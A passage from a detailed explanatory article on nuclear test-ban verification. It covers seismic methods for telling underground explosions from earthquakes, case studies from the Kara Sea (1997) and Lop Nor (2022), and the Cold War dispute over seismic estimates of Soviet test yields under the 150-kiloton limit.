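Richard J. Barber Associates, in a history that ARPA commissioned, points out that the *Post* had exaggerated the summary and that only a small minority of the participants ever endorsed it publicly. By then some Pentagon officials regarded the seismic work as an expense that ARPA had to bear to keep test-ban supporters happy. In 1972 the agency planned to finish the work within two years, but Barber Associates concludes that the controversy made this politically impossible.

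### Decline and successors

The WWSSN had no such protection. It cost less than $1 million a year to run, which covered an annual visit to each station for repairs and calibration. ARPA stopped paying in 1967, and no other agency took over the full cost. The National Science Foundation contributed $283,500 a year, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) took over the stations in the early 1970s. By the time of the National Academies review, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit, and the quality of the records was starting to decline. The panel asked for at least $860,000 a year, but the White House budget office had just removed a request for the network from the USGS budget.

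The photographic records were also becoming obsolete. Researchers who wanted to analyse a record by computer had to trace it by hand first, and film could not capture very weak and very strong waves at the same setting. In the late 1970s 13 stations received digital recorders, although a National Academies Press publication recommended about 50. The USGS closed the network in 1996. Its old records are still useful and are becoming available online. *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014) explains how to correct them for the behaviour of the instruments.

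In 1986 a consortium of American universities, the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), founded a digital replacement, the Global Seismographic Network. The National Science Foundation and the Defense Department paid for its development, according to the USGS. It kept the WWSSN's common technical standards and open data, and reached places the older network never had. *This year, the Global Seismographic Network* (2004) reports that by 2004 it had 136 stations in 59 countries, some of them in Siberia. More than 100 host organisations and local networks took part. Some stations also supply data to the CTBTO, according to Project IDA's *Project Funding and Affiliated Organizations*.

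Other countries run their own digital networks, and many share data through the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks. The federation has designated a worldwide set of "backbone" stations, and IRIS archives and distributes their records. Operators that monitor earthquakes only within their own country share less, often because they lack money or equipment, but a growing number now contribute, according to an account published by Tudor Rose.

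## How is an underground explosion told apart from an earthquake?

Seismologists used open archives to compare thousands of earthquakes with known explosions, and found measurable properties of a seismic record, called discriminants, that help tell the two apart. No discriminant works for every event, so analysts apply several in turn, starting with those that rule out the most earthquakes.

### Location and depth

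Much of the world's seismic activity lies under the ocean, where a secret test would be very hard to carry out. Hydrophones would pick up a blast in the water, and a test beneath the seabed would need a large drilling operation. Analysts therefore count an event at sea as an earthquake if the hydrophones recorded nothing. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 Office of Technology Assessment report, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 550 earthquakes of mb 4.0 or more each year, only about 183 of them under land.

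Location works at any magnitude if enough stations record the event. It fails when the uncertainty ellipse crosses a coastline, and it cannot distinguish an explosion from an earthquake at a test site, such as the magnitude 4 earthquake at the American site in Nevada on 12 September 1997.

Depth comes next. The deepest nuclear explosions took place about 2.5 km down, and almost nobody has drilled a hole deeper than 10 km. If analysts are confident that an event was deeper than 15 km, they can call it an earthquake. The best evidence is often a reflection called pP, a P wave that first travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and then follows the direct P wave to the station. For a distant station, where both waves leave the source steeply, the delay between them is roughly

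delay ≈ 2h / v

where h is the depth and v is the speed of P waves in the rock above. At 6 km per second, a source 15 km down produces a delay of 5 seconds. A test at 600 m produces a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the reflection merges with the P wave.

Depth can also be used to tell small earthquakes from explosions if the signals are clear. But many earthquakes are too shallow for depth to rule out an explosion, and noise can hide the pP wave used to estimate depth. A wrong depth can also make a real explosion look like an earthquake, as the 130 km calculated for the Gnome test would have done.

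An event's depth and location are usually enough to classify it. Lynn Sykes and others, cited by Richards and Zavales, found that 90 per cent of events of mb 4.5 or more were either deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out to sea. Analysts have to examine the seismic waves to classify the remaining 10 per cent.

### Why first motion disappointed

The Geneva experts of 1958 expected to tell explosions from earthquakes by checking whether the P wave's first movement was upward at every station. The theory was sound, but a P wave usually emerges from the background noise as a gradually growing oscillation, so it is often impossible to tell whether it first moved up or down.

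The Hardtack II tests showed that beyond 2,000 km the first movement was a smaller fraction of the whole signal than officials had assumed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials learned this at a Washington meeting in late December 1958 and asked the Berkner panel to consider other criteria.

First motion also cannot prove that an event was an explosion. One clear downward movement shows that it was an earthquake, but an earthquake can produce upward movements at every station if there are no stations where the ground first moves down. The method still helps identify earthquakes large enough for their signals to be well above the noise.

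### mb against Ms

The discriminant that replaced it compares two magnitudes of the same event. Analysts measure mb on waves with a period of about one second and Ms on surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. A fault slips over a large area, while an explosion starts from a small cavity and is over much sooner, so an earthquake puts more of its energy into long-period waves. Its shearing motion also produces surface waves more efficiently. An earthquake therefore has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb.

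In 1963, James Brune and others compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. They reported that most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from explosions with short-period waves of the same size. The Long Shot test in Alaska had a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same short-period magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. By 1971, comparing the two magnitudes appeared to work in Nevada for events below mb 4. Earthquakes there had an Ms that averaged 0.8 units higher than that of explosions with the same mb, which means their surface waves were about six times as large.

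A worked example shows how analysts use the gap. In October 1983 China exploded a device at its Lop Nor test site with an mb of 5.5 and an Ms of 4.2, according to Kim and Richards (1996), in *Characterization of Seismic Source and Path in Central Eurasia*. If the Nevada gap applied at Lop Nor, an earthquake with the same mb would have an Ms of about 5.0. One dividing line that seismologists have fitted to known events is

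Ms = 1.68 mb − 4.825

At mb 5.5, the line is at Ms 4.4. The explosion lies 0.2 below it, on the explosion side, and the earthquake lies 0.6 above it. A larger Chinese test in August 1990, with an mb of 6.2 and an Ms of 4.4, lies 1.2 below the line.

A small Chinese test in December 1984 looks like an earthquake. With an mb of 4.7, its Ms of 4.2 was more than a full unit above the line. That Ms came from only one station and may be an error. *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (Condon, Keeble and Selby, 2022) describes how automatic processing can attach surface waves from a distant event to a closer one.

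Small explosions are the main difficulty, because their surface waves are often too weak to distinguish from the noise. In the 1980s, Ms was hard to measure at stations outside the Soviet Union for Soviet events below mb 4.5. Deep earthquakes can be mistaken for explosions because they also produce weak surface waves, but their depth usually identifies them as earthquakes.

The slope of the line also matters for small events. At mb 4.6 the line above is at Ms 2.9. A line with a slope of 1 that meets it at mb 5.5 would be at 3.5, and would leave more small explosions on the explosion side. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, use a slope of 1. They start from the assumption that an event might be an explosion and screen it out only if the evidence against this is strong. They calculate the uncertainty as

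total error² = model error² + station noise² / n

where n is the number of stations. Adding stations shrinks the second term but not the first, which covers whatever the correction formulas get wrong about a particular event. When Anderson and colleagues left out the first term, their procedure wrongly screened out the 2009 North Korean test, which had an unusually large Ms. With the term included, the test stayed under suspicion.

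They call the physics behind the method "quite mature". But one of them, Neil Selby, later wrote in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) that the physical basis was still not fully understood.

### P against S

In the early 1960s, the Harvard seismologist Don Leet noticed that records of nuclear tests often showed a strong P wave and no S wave, and he proposed this "lonesome P" as a discriminant. As with first motion, the reasoning was that an explosion pushes rock outward, while an earthquake shears it. But many explosions also produced S waves, and the idea fell out of favour. After this and similar failures, seismologists gave little weight to a discriminant until it had passed strict tests on real events.

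In the 1990s seismologists revived the method by measuring the ratio of P to S energy at high frequencies, above about 4 cycles per second, where it better distinguishes explosions from earthquakes. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so the method needs a station at regional distance, preferably one with records of past explosions and earthquakes from the same area. But it can work on events of magnitude 3.5 or less that have no measurable surface waves.

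Comparing P and S waves can also fail badly. Some nuclear explosions produce S-type waves as strong, relative to their P waves, as those from earthquakes on similar paths. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham explain in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the CTBTO's data centre calculates a P/S score for events but does not use it for screening. A working group of member states decided that the score created too great a risk of screening out a real explosion.

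None of these methods reliably separates a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, since both are small, sudden sources. But blasts of 0.1 kt or more at American mines are nearly always a series of over a hundred small charges fired with short delays, which spreads out the source and makes it look more like a small earthquake. A single charge above about 0.5 kt usually leaves visible damage at the surface. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment put the identification threshold for a network with stations inside the Soviet Union at about mb 3.5, mainly because of chemical blasts. Some experts thought 3.0 was achievable.

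### Reconstructing the source and matching old records

Seismologists can use several good records of an event to infer the forces at its source. They express these forces as a moment tensor, a three-by-three table of numbers. An ideal explosion pushes equally in every direction, so the three diagonal entries are equal and all the others are zero. For slip on a fault, with suitably chosen axes, the diagonal entries are +M, −M and 0. These add up to zero because the rock changes shape but not volume. Seismologists can therefore test for an explosion by calculating how much of the tensor represents a change in volume.

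Real sources mix the two patterns, and very shallow sources are hard to resolve. The calculation also needs clear long-period waves, so it seldom works much below magnitude 3.5 without nearby stations. Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and colleagues have developed a better statistical method for sorting the tensors. Newswise's *nuclear tests detectable with 99 accuracy* gives the method's success rate on a set of known American tests as 99 per cent, up from 82 per cent.

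The last method compares a new record with old ones from the same station. Two explosions in the same tunnel system send waves along almost the same path, so their records have nearly the same shape even if one is much weaker. For two records x and y, lined up in time, the correlation is

C = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

A correlation of 1 means two seismic waveforms have identical shapes, whatever their sizes, and unrelated noise gives a value near 0. Because the calculation uses the whole waveform, it can find events too weak for ordinary detection. It is of little use at a new site, where there is no earlier recording to match.

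Correlation also produces long lists to check. *Review of IDC XSEL for Sept 1, 2019* (Brogan, 2020) reports that an experimental process at the CTBTO's data centre built 318 events for that day from matching waveforms. Only eleven matched events in the bulletin reviewed by human analysts. Some of the rest may have been real events too small for the bulletin.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, eleven months after Russia signed the CTBT, stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. The closest treaty station, an array in northern Norway, was down for repairs. The prototype data centre in Virginia still located the event automatically within about an hour, but its first analysis suggested it might have been on land and might have been an explosion.

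Washington was also suspicious because Russia had been carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site that month. On 28 August the *Washington Times* reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test. The official statement, quoted by the Arms Control Association, referred to "a seismic event with explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake.

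By then Norwegian and Russian seismologists had collected records from stations outside the treaty network, including the whole Finnish national network. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, 1997) places the event in the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. A visual search of records from Spitsbergen found a magnitude 2.6 aftershock from the same place four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would not produce a detectable one.

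Several standard discriminants did not help. Ringdal and his colleagues could not determine the depth, found no Rayleigh waves from which to measure Ms, and considered the P/S ratio inconclusive. They thought the offshore location suggested an earthquake but did not reach a firm conclusion.

Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, were much more definite. They compared the event with a 1990 Soviet nuclear test recorded at the same station in northern Finland. The gap between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer for the new event, which placed it roughly 80 km farther from the station than the test site. They also found a low P/S ratio, like that of an earthquake. Their simplest argument was that the sea there is about 400 m deep, and nobody had reported a drilling operation, underwater sound or radioactive debris. The case for an earthquake depended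 mainly on location, since the two groups disagreed about the P/S ratio.

The official view changed slowly. In September a classified Air Force study concluded that the event was most likely a small earthquake about 130 km from the test site (Nilsen 1997), but officials kept calling it unresolved. The Pentagon withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present the evidence at a research meeting on 25 September. Sykes said publicly in October that experts in four countries now agreed it was an earthquake. On 4 November the CIA announced that an outside panel had found the event "was not nuclear", according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

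Outside seismologists probably sped up this retreat. They supplied much of the decisive data, and their public agreement made the suspicion hard to maintain. But the Air Force study shows that some government analysts had reached the same conclusion weeks before the CIA announced it.

### Lop Nor, February 2022

A larger event near the Chinese test site, of mb 4.8, was much easier to identify. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied it using four of the methods above in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*.

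Researchers first compared one seismic event's records from stations in central Asia with older records, and found that they looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. They then located the event together with historical tests whose positions were already well known. Holding those positions fixed reveals errors in the assumed wave speeds, which can be corrected for the new event. This placed the event about 25 km north-west of the tunnels where China had tested.

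The moment tensor showed almost no change in volume. It matched slip on a reverse fault, where compression pushes one block of rock up over another, at a depth of 20 to 25 km. Reflections from the surface, recorded in Alaska, agreed with that depth, for which the pP formula gives a delay of about seven or eight seconds after the P wave. The depth alone rules out a nuclear test, and the fault fits the local landscape. A far weaker event near Lop Nor in 2020 left too little signal for most of these methods and is still disputed.

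### Machine learning

Since the late 2010s, many seismologists have trained neural networks to tell explosions from earthquakes. Srivastava (2026) traces the idea back to a small 1990 network that separated earthquakes from blasts with more than 93 per cent accuracy on its test set.

Most of the recent neural networks are trained on mine blasts, which are plentiful. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 records from more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest. Their networks classified each record as an earthquake, an explosion, a surface event such as a landslide, or noise. The best were more than 92 per cent accurate on data similar to their training data.

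Nuclear tests are harder to study. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, trained a network on 25,170 P-wave records of nuclear explosions and as many of earthquakes. To get enough nuclear data, they had to reuse records with the arrival time shifted. They never split explosions from the same location between the training and test data, so the network could not succeed merely by recognising a test site. The network was about 90 per cent accurate. A 10 per cent error rate would mean misclassifying about 100 of the 1,044 nuclear records and 100 of the 1,000 earthquake records they held back. Combining records from several stations should reduce these errors, which are for single records.

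An earlier classifier that Barama helped build scored over 95 per cent in validation, according to *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*. Validation data usually resemble the training data, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to performance at a new site. Adding measurements that seismologists consider informative, such as the direction of first motion, improved the newer network only slightly.

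The shortage of examples is hard to overcome, because nearly all underground tests took place at a few sites and most states have stopped testing. A state that wanted to hide a test might well choose a place where its rivals have no explosion records. Researchers can simulate the missing explosions, as *Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data* (2025) describes for events below magnitude 4 near the North Korean site. The early results are promising, but an inaccurate rock model makes the simulated explosions unrealistic.

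A network trained on unbalanced data can also misclassify events. *PRIME-DP* (2024) describes a Chinese experiment in which a network trained only on 251 local events labelled every mine collapse as an explosion, because explosions dominated its training set. A version that was first trained on a much larger general collection classified 95.2 per cent of 168 test events correctly.

### False alarms and missed tests

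Nuclear tests are extremely rare among seismic events, so an accuracy of 90 or even 99 per cent is less useful than it sounds. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin now lists 34,000 to 39,000 events a year. About 65 per cent of them, or roughly 23,000, are of mb 3.5 or more, the level at which screening begins. Suppose that one of these is a secret test and that a classifier makes the same proportion of errors on tests as on everything else.

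| Error rate | False alarms a year | Chance that a flagged event is the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,300 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1% | 230 | 1 in 230 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 1 in 24 |

Even the best of these classifiers would be wrong about nearly every event it flagged, so analysts use location and depth first and want several discriminants to agree before they suspect a test. Combining methods helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because several of them tend to misclassify the same small, shallow earthquakes.

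Analysts can move the dividing line to reduce either false alarms or missed tests, but reducing one increases the other. Suppose earthquakes have an Ms 0.8 units larger than explosions on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.25. A line halfway between the averages misclassifies about 5 per cent of each group. Moving it 0.2 units towards the earthquakes cuts missed explosions to under 1 per cent but raises false alarms to 21 per cent.

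The CTBTO's data centre accepts many false alarms to miss very few tests. Villagrán and colleagues found that the centre screens out about 32 per cent of all listed events as natural or otherwise irrelevant to the treaty. Another 14 per cent, around 5,000 a year, are not screened out, and 19 per cent have too little data to judge. Few of these are suspicious in any ordinary sense, and member states decide which to examine further.

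In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a seismic network outside the Soviet Union would identify 90 per cent of events there at mb 4.0. About 18 land earthquakes a year would remain unidentified, but a government planning a secret test of that size would have only a one-in-ten chance of escaping identification. If the chances were independent, three such tests would all escape only once in a thousand attempts. A smaller or muffled explosion would have a better chance.

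## How is yield estimated, and did the Soviet Union exceed 150 kilotons?

After the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited weapons tests to 150 kt, seismologists had to estimate the yield of each Soviet test. American officials and many American seismologists disagreed about these estimates for more than a decade, although they had much the same seismic records.

### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists estimate yield from the body-wave magnitude with a straight-line formula:

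mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion at the site. The slope b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. To find a and b, seismologists plot the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they know and fit a line through the points. The original American line rested on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The government kept its exact constants secret, but scientists have published their own. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these two formulas:

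Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y)

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Suppose a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk registers at mb 6.1. With the Nevada constants, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, and the yield is about 490 kt. With the Semipalatinsk constants, log Y is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.20, and the yield is about 160 kt. The same record therefore indicates a yield either more than three times the legal limit or roughly at the limit, depending on which constants are used.

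The constants depend partly on the device's depth and the rock around it. Hard rock below the water table transmits the shock well, while dry, porous ground absorbs much of it. These conditions can vary within a single test site. Ringdal (1989) found that the relation between mb and yield differed between the north-east and south-west of Shagan River, the part of Semipalatinsk where the Soviet Union conducted the site's largest tests.

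The main difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk is in the upper mantle. Plate movements have recently deformed the western United States, and the upper mantle there is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so P waves lose much of their strength as they pass through it. The mantle under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so a Soviet test produced larger P waves at distant stations than an equal American one. Seismologists call this difference the bias between the sites, and subtract a correction for it before applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test.

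The Office of Technology Assessment listed several kinds of evidence for the correction, including high heat flow and unusual electrical conductivity in the western United States, and a loss of high frequencies from waves that had crossed the mantle there. Surface waves offered a more direct comparison because they largely bypass the hot zone. For explosions with equally large surface waves, mb was 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. However, an explosion can also release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts its surface waves and makes this comparison less reliable.

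The United States had early warning of the problem from its 1965 Long Shot test, on an Alaskan island with a cooler mantle. The device yielded 80 kt, but the Nevada formula gave 300 kt (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

### How scatter in magnitude affects the yield

Even with the right constants, stations disagree about the magnitude of an explosion. Their readings typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units, which falls to between 0.1 and 0.15 after analysts correct for the known peculiarities of each station. Dividing an error in magnitude by the slope b gives the error in the logarithm of the yield. About 95 per cent of readings fall within two standard deviations, so the usual "uncertainty factor" is

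F = 10^(2σ/b)

where σ is the standard deviation of the magnitude. With b = 0.75, a σ of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.8, and a σ of 0.15 gives 2.5. Averaging many stations reduces the factor, but it cannot remove errors that all the stations share, such as an unusually good fit between the device and the surrounding rock.

In the 1980s American officials put the uncertainty in yield estimates for Soviet tests at a factor of 2. This means that 95% of estimates for a test of exactly 150 kt would fall between 75 and 300 kt. The table shows how often such a test would appear to exceed the limit if the bias correction were right, leaving only random error.

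| Result for a true yield of 150 kt | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 150 kt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Estimate above 200 kt | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Estimate above 225 kt | 12% | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least one estimate above 225 kt in 20 tests | 92% | 37% | 2% |

A state that always tested at the 150 kt limit would appear to exceed it half the time, however good the instruments. If the uncertainty were a factor of 2, at least one estimate in 20 tests would almost certainly be 50 per cent too high. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this with policing a speed limit, where officers allow for errors in radar and speedometers. It thought that, by the same standard, only an estimate of about 180 to 190 kt would indicate a likely violation.

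In 1987, Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might have been as large as 300 kt. That was possible but unlikely, because a 300 kt test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kt or less. The chance of three such tests all measuring that low was about one in 64,000. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, pointed out that a country that cheated with a 300 kt test might equally well have it measured at 450 or 500 kt.

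This reply applies only to random error. A mistaken bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, and a tester who knew that the correction was too large could have exceeded the limit by the difference with little risk of detection. The argument about Soviet compliance was therefore mostly about the size of the correction.

Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining different waves. If several methods have the same uncertainty factor K and their errors are unrelated, the combined factor is

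F = K^(1/√Z)

where Z is the number of methods. A factor of 2 falls to 1.6 with two methods and to 1.5 with three. At Nevada the factor was 1.45 for P waves, 1.74 for Lg and 2.13 for a measure of source strength based on surface waves. Giving more weight to the more precise methods brought the combined factor down to 1.33.

### The charge of "likely" violations

Ease of verification was not the reason for the 150 kt limit. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kt, and President Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised the figure overnight after learning that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150 kt. Van der Vink and Paine believe that Washington preferred the higher limit because it interfered little with American weapons work.

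The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the calibration problem. Once the treaty was ratified, each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area. But the Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. As a result, the United States went for years without the data that would have improved its measurements. The exchange would still have left some doubt, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields it received.

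When the two governments began observing the limit in 1976, AFTAC reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. The panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

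That caution was reasonable for an intelligence agency, but it made the estimates a poor basis for accusations. If the true bias was 0.35 units and an analyst subtracted half of it, the remaining 0.175, divided by Nevada's slope of 0.81, would inflate every yield estimate by a factor of about 1.6. A legal 150 kt test would then appear to be roughly 250 kt.

Critics of the treaty were suspicious of the correction. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that had seemed to be around 300 kt, and that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about double the limit. But too small a correction would produce the same apparent violations. With the full correction of 0.35, a test that had seemed to be 300 kt without correction would come out at about 110 kt.

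The Reagan administration nevertheless reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Several Shagan River tests had a larger mb than American tests of 150 kt, which supported the charge. The largest Soviet explosions there had also grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit from the start, the later tests must have exceeded it.

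The first observation depended on the bias correction, and the second on a guess about Soviet behaviour. The second observation could also be explained in other ways. Tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

### The seismologists' reply

Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey were among those who disputed the charge. Sykes had served on the American team that negotiated the treaty, according to the biographical note in Sykes (2000). In *Physics Today* in 1987, Evernden and Marsh blamed the false charges of cheating on a failure to allow for differences between test sites.

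Sykes and colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 from public data, using a bias correction of 0.35. P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kt, averaging 153 kt. Including surface waves lowered the largest estimate, for a test in December 1981, to 161 kt and the average to 150 kt. These results are what one would expect if the Soviet Union tested close to the limit but not above it. However, the P-wave and surface-wave estimates were not independent, because Sykes and colleagues had chosen the correction to make the P-wave estimates agree with the surface-wave ones.

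The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in 1988 by looking at all the tests together. About ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 might have had best estimates above 150 kt, depending on the method, and about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when estimated the same way. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected at the 90 per cent confidence level if no test had exceeded 150 kt. Statisticians at Livermore had already found the pattern consistent with compliance. Their judgment is perhaps more telling, because a weapons laboratory had little reason to favour tighter limits on testing.

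Officials had meanwhile increased the correction several times, as successive scientific panels recommended, but the charge of a likely Soviet violation remained. At a congressional hearing on the 1988 assessment, administration witnesses called the study "flawed" but gave no technical evidence when the committee asked for it. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine, who give this account, both had an interest in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured an end to testing.

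### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate verification around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, causing a short circuit that moves up the cable as the wave grows. Instruments at the surface track the short circuit's position at fixed intervals during the first few thousandths of a second to measure how fast the shock is spreading. In the same rock, a larger explosion drives a faster shock.

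The method avoids the bias problem because the signal never passes through the mantle, but it requires exact distances. Van der Vink and Paine write that, for a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the crushing point on the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kt.

CORRTEX also needs a model of the rock, and analysts must decide which part of the record to use. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kt in granite, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave estimates from 45 to 175 kt, with an average of 110 kt. Narrowing the window to 3.7 milliseconds lowered the average to 60 kt. Analysts knew from earlier tests in similar rock which window to use.

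In 1986 the administration predicted, based on four trials in Nevada, that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kt. It described the method as direct and inherently more accurate than seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismologists could also achieve a factor of 1.3 at Semipalatinsk if they could calibrate the site with a few explosions of known yield. CORRTEX could measure those explosions, and afterwards foreign technicians would not need to attend every large test.

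CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, because it requires a hole drilled beside the device in advance. A Pentagon official who left the administration in 1988 wrote that colleagues who wanted to delay a complete test ban saw this limitation as an advantage. Soviet motives for accepting the method are less clear. Van der Vink and Paine suggest that Soviet negotiators did not want to offend Washington during other arms talks, and that Soviet weapons scientists may also have welcomed the diversion.

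### The Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site with both CORRTEX and seismographs, in return for the same access in Nevada. Teams from each country visited the other's site in January 1988 to prepare. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two nuclear explosions that year, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from the other country attended each one.

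The Nevada test embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX. Press reports put the CORRTEX results at 155 to 163 kt, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists using distant stations obtained 140 kt, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test had been legal. They were probably right, since a reading of 160 kt from a 140 kt explosion is well within a factor of 1.3. But Washington had refused to give Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

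At Semipalatinsk, the cable measurements gave scientists an independent check on the seismic method. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kt from P waves and surface waves, using calibration curves drawn up before the test. Their result was very close to the on-site measurements, closer than they could have counted on with an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, or about 1.6 at the usual 95 per cent. With only half of a 0.35 bias correction, the same test would have appeared as about 185 kt. This was strong evidence for the full correction, although one explosion could not calibrate every part of the site.

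The experiment also showed that teams could bring their equipment to a rival's test site and measure a weapon's yield there. The new verification protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to use the cable method at the other's site for tests planned above 50 kt, and to record those explosions at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. Each side could also inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kt. The protocol combined the cable method, which the administration preferred, with seismic monitoring inside the testing country, which American scientists had begun near Semipalatinsk in 1986 under a private agreement.

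In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the old charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. It entered into force in December, when the two governments exchanged the boundaries of their test sites (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1994, *A Study of Small Explosions and Earthquakes Near the Semipalatinsk Test Site*). The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so American teams never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

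### The yields Moscow published

Soviet scientists began to publish yields in 1989, and Russia announced more in the early 1990s. The 1989 list covered 96 explosions at Semipalatinsk, all before 1973, and gave yields for some of them. Because the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the list was not direct evidence of whether any test had broken it. But researchers could use the published yields to check the formula Western seismologists had used for the site, which also applied to the disputed tests.

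The first comparison covered only four of the listed explosions, those for which van der Vink and Paine had Lg measurements from Norway. All four matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Ringdal also found that the Norwegian Lg readings could give very accurate yields when the signal was strong enough. *The stability of rms Lg measurements and their potential for accurate estimation* (Hansen, Ringdal and Richards, 1990) gives further support by comparing stations in Norway, the Soviet Union and China. The stations' relative Lg readings agreed to about 0.03 magnitude units from one explosion to the next, or roughly 10 per cent in yield.

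Moscow could have published false figures. If it had understated every yield by the same proportion, the points would still have fallen on a neat line, but the line would have been in the wrong place. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* provides a check on this. It adjusts explosions of known yield from other parts of the world to conditions at Shagan River and obtains

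mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀(Y)

Leaving out the published Soviet yields hardly changes the line, and the 1988 cable measurements also support it. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) reanalyzes P waves, and its results also closely match the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

This line would give about 110 kt for the earlier example of mb 6.1, instead of 160 kt. Part of the difference arises because the study recalculated the magnitudes with its own station corrections, and a formula is reliable only for magnitudes measured in the same way. Both estimates are far below the 490 kt that the Nevada constants give.

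The seismologists who disputed the charge were right about the bias, and a large enough correction for it removes the evidence for repeated Soviet tests far above 150 kt. Their methods cannot rule out an occasional test of 160 or 170 kt. But because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

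## How did American seismologists come to work near Semipalatinsk in 1986?

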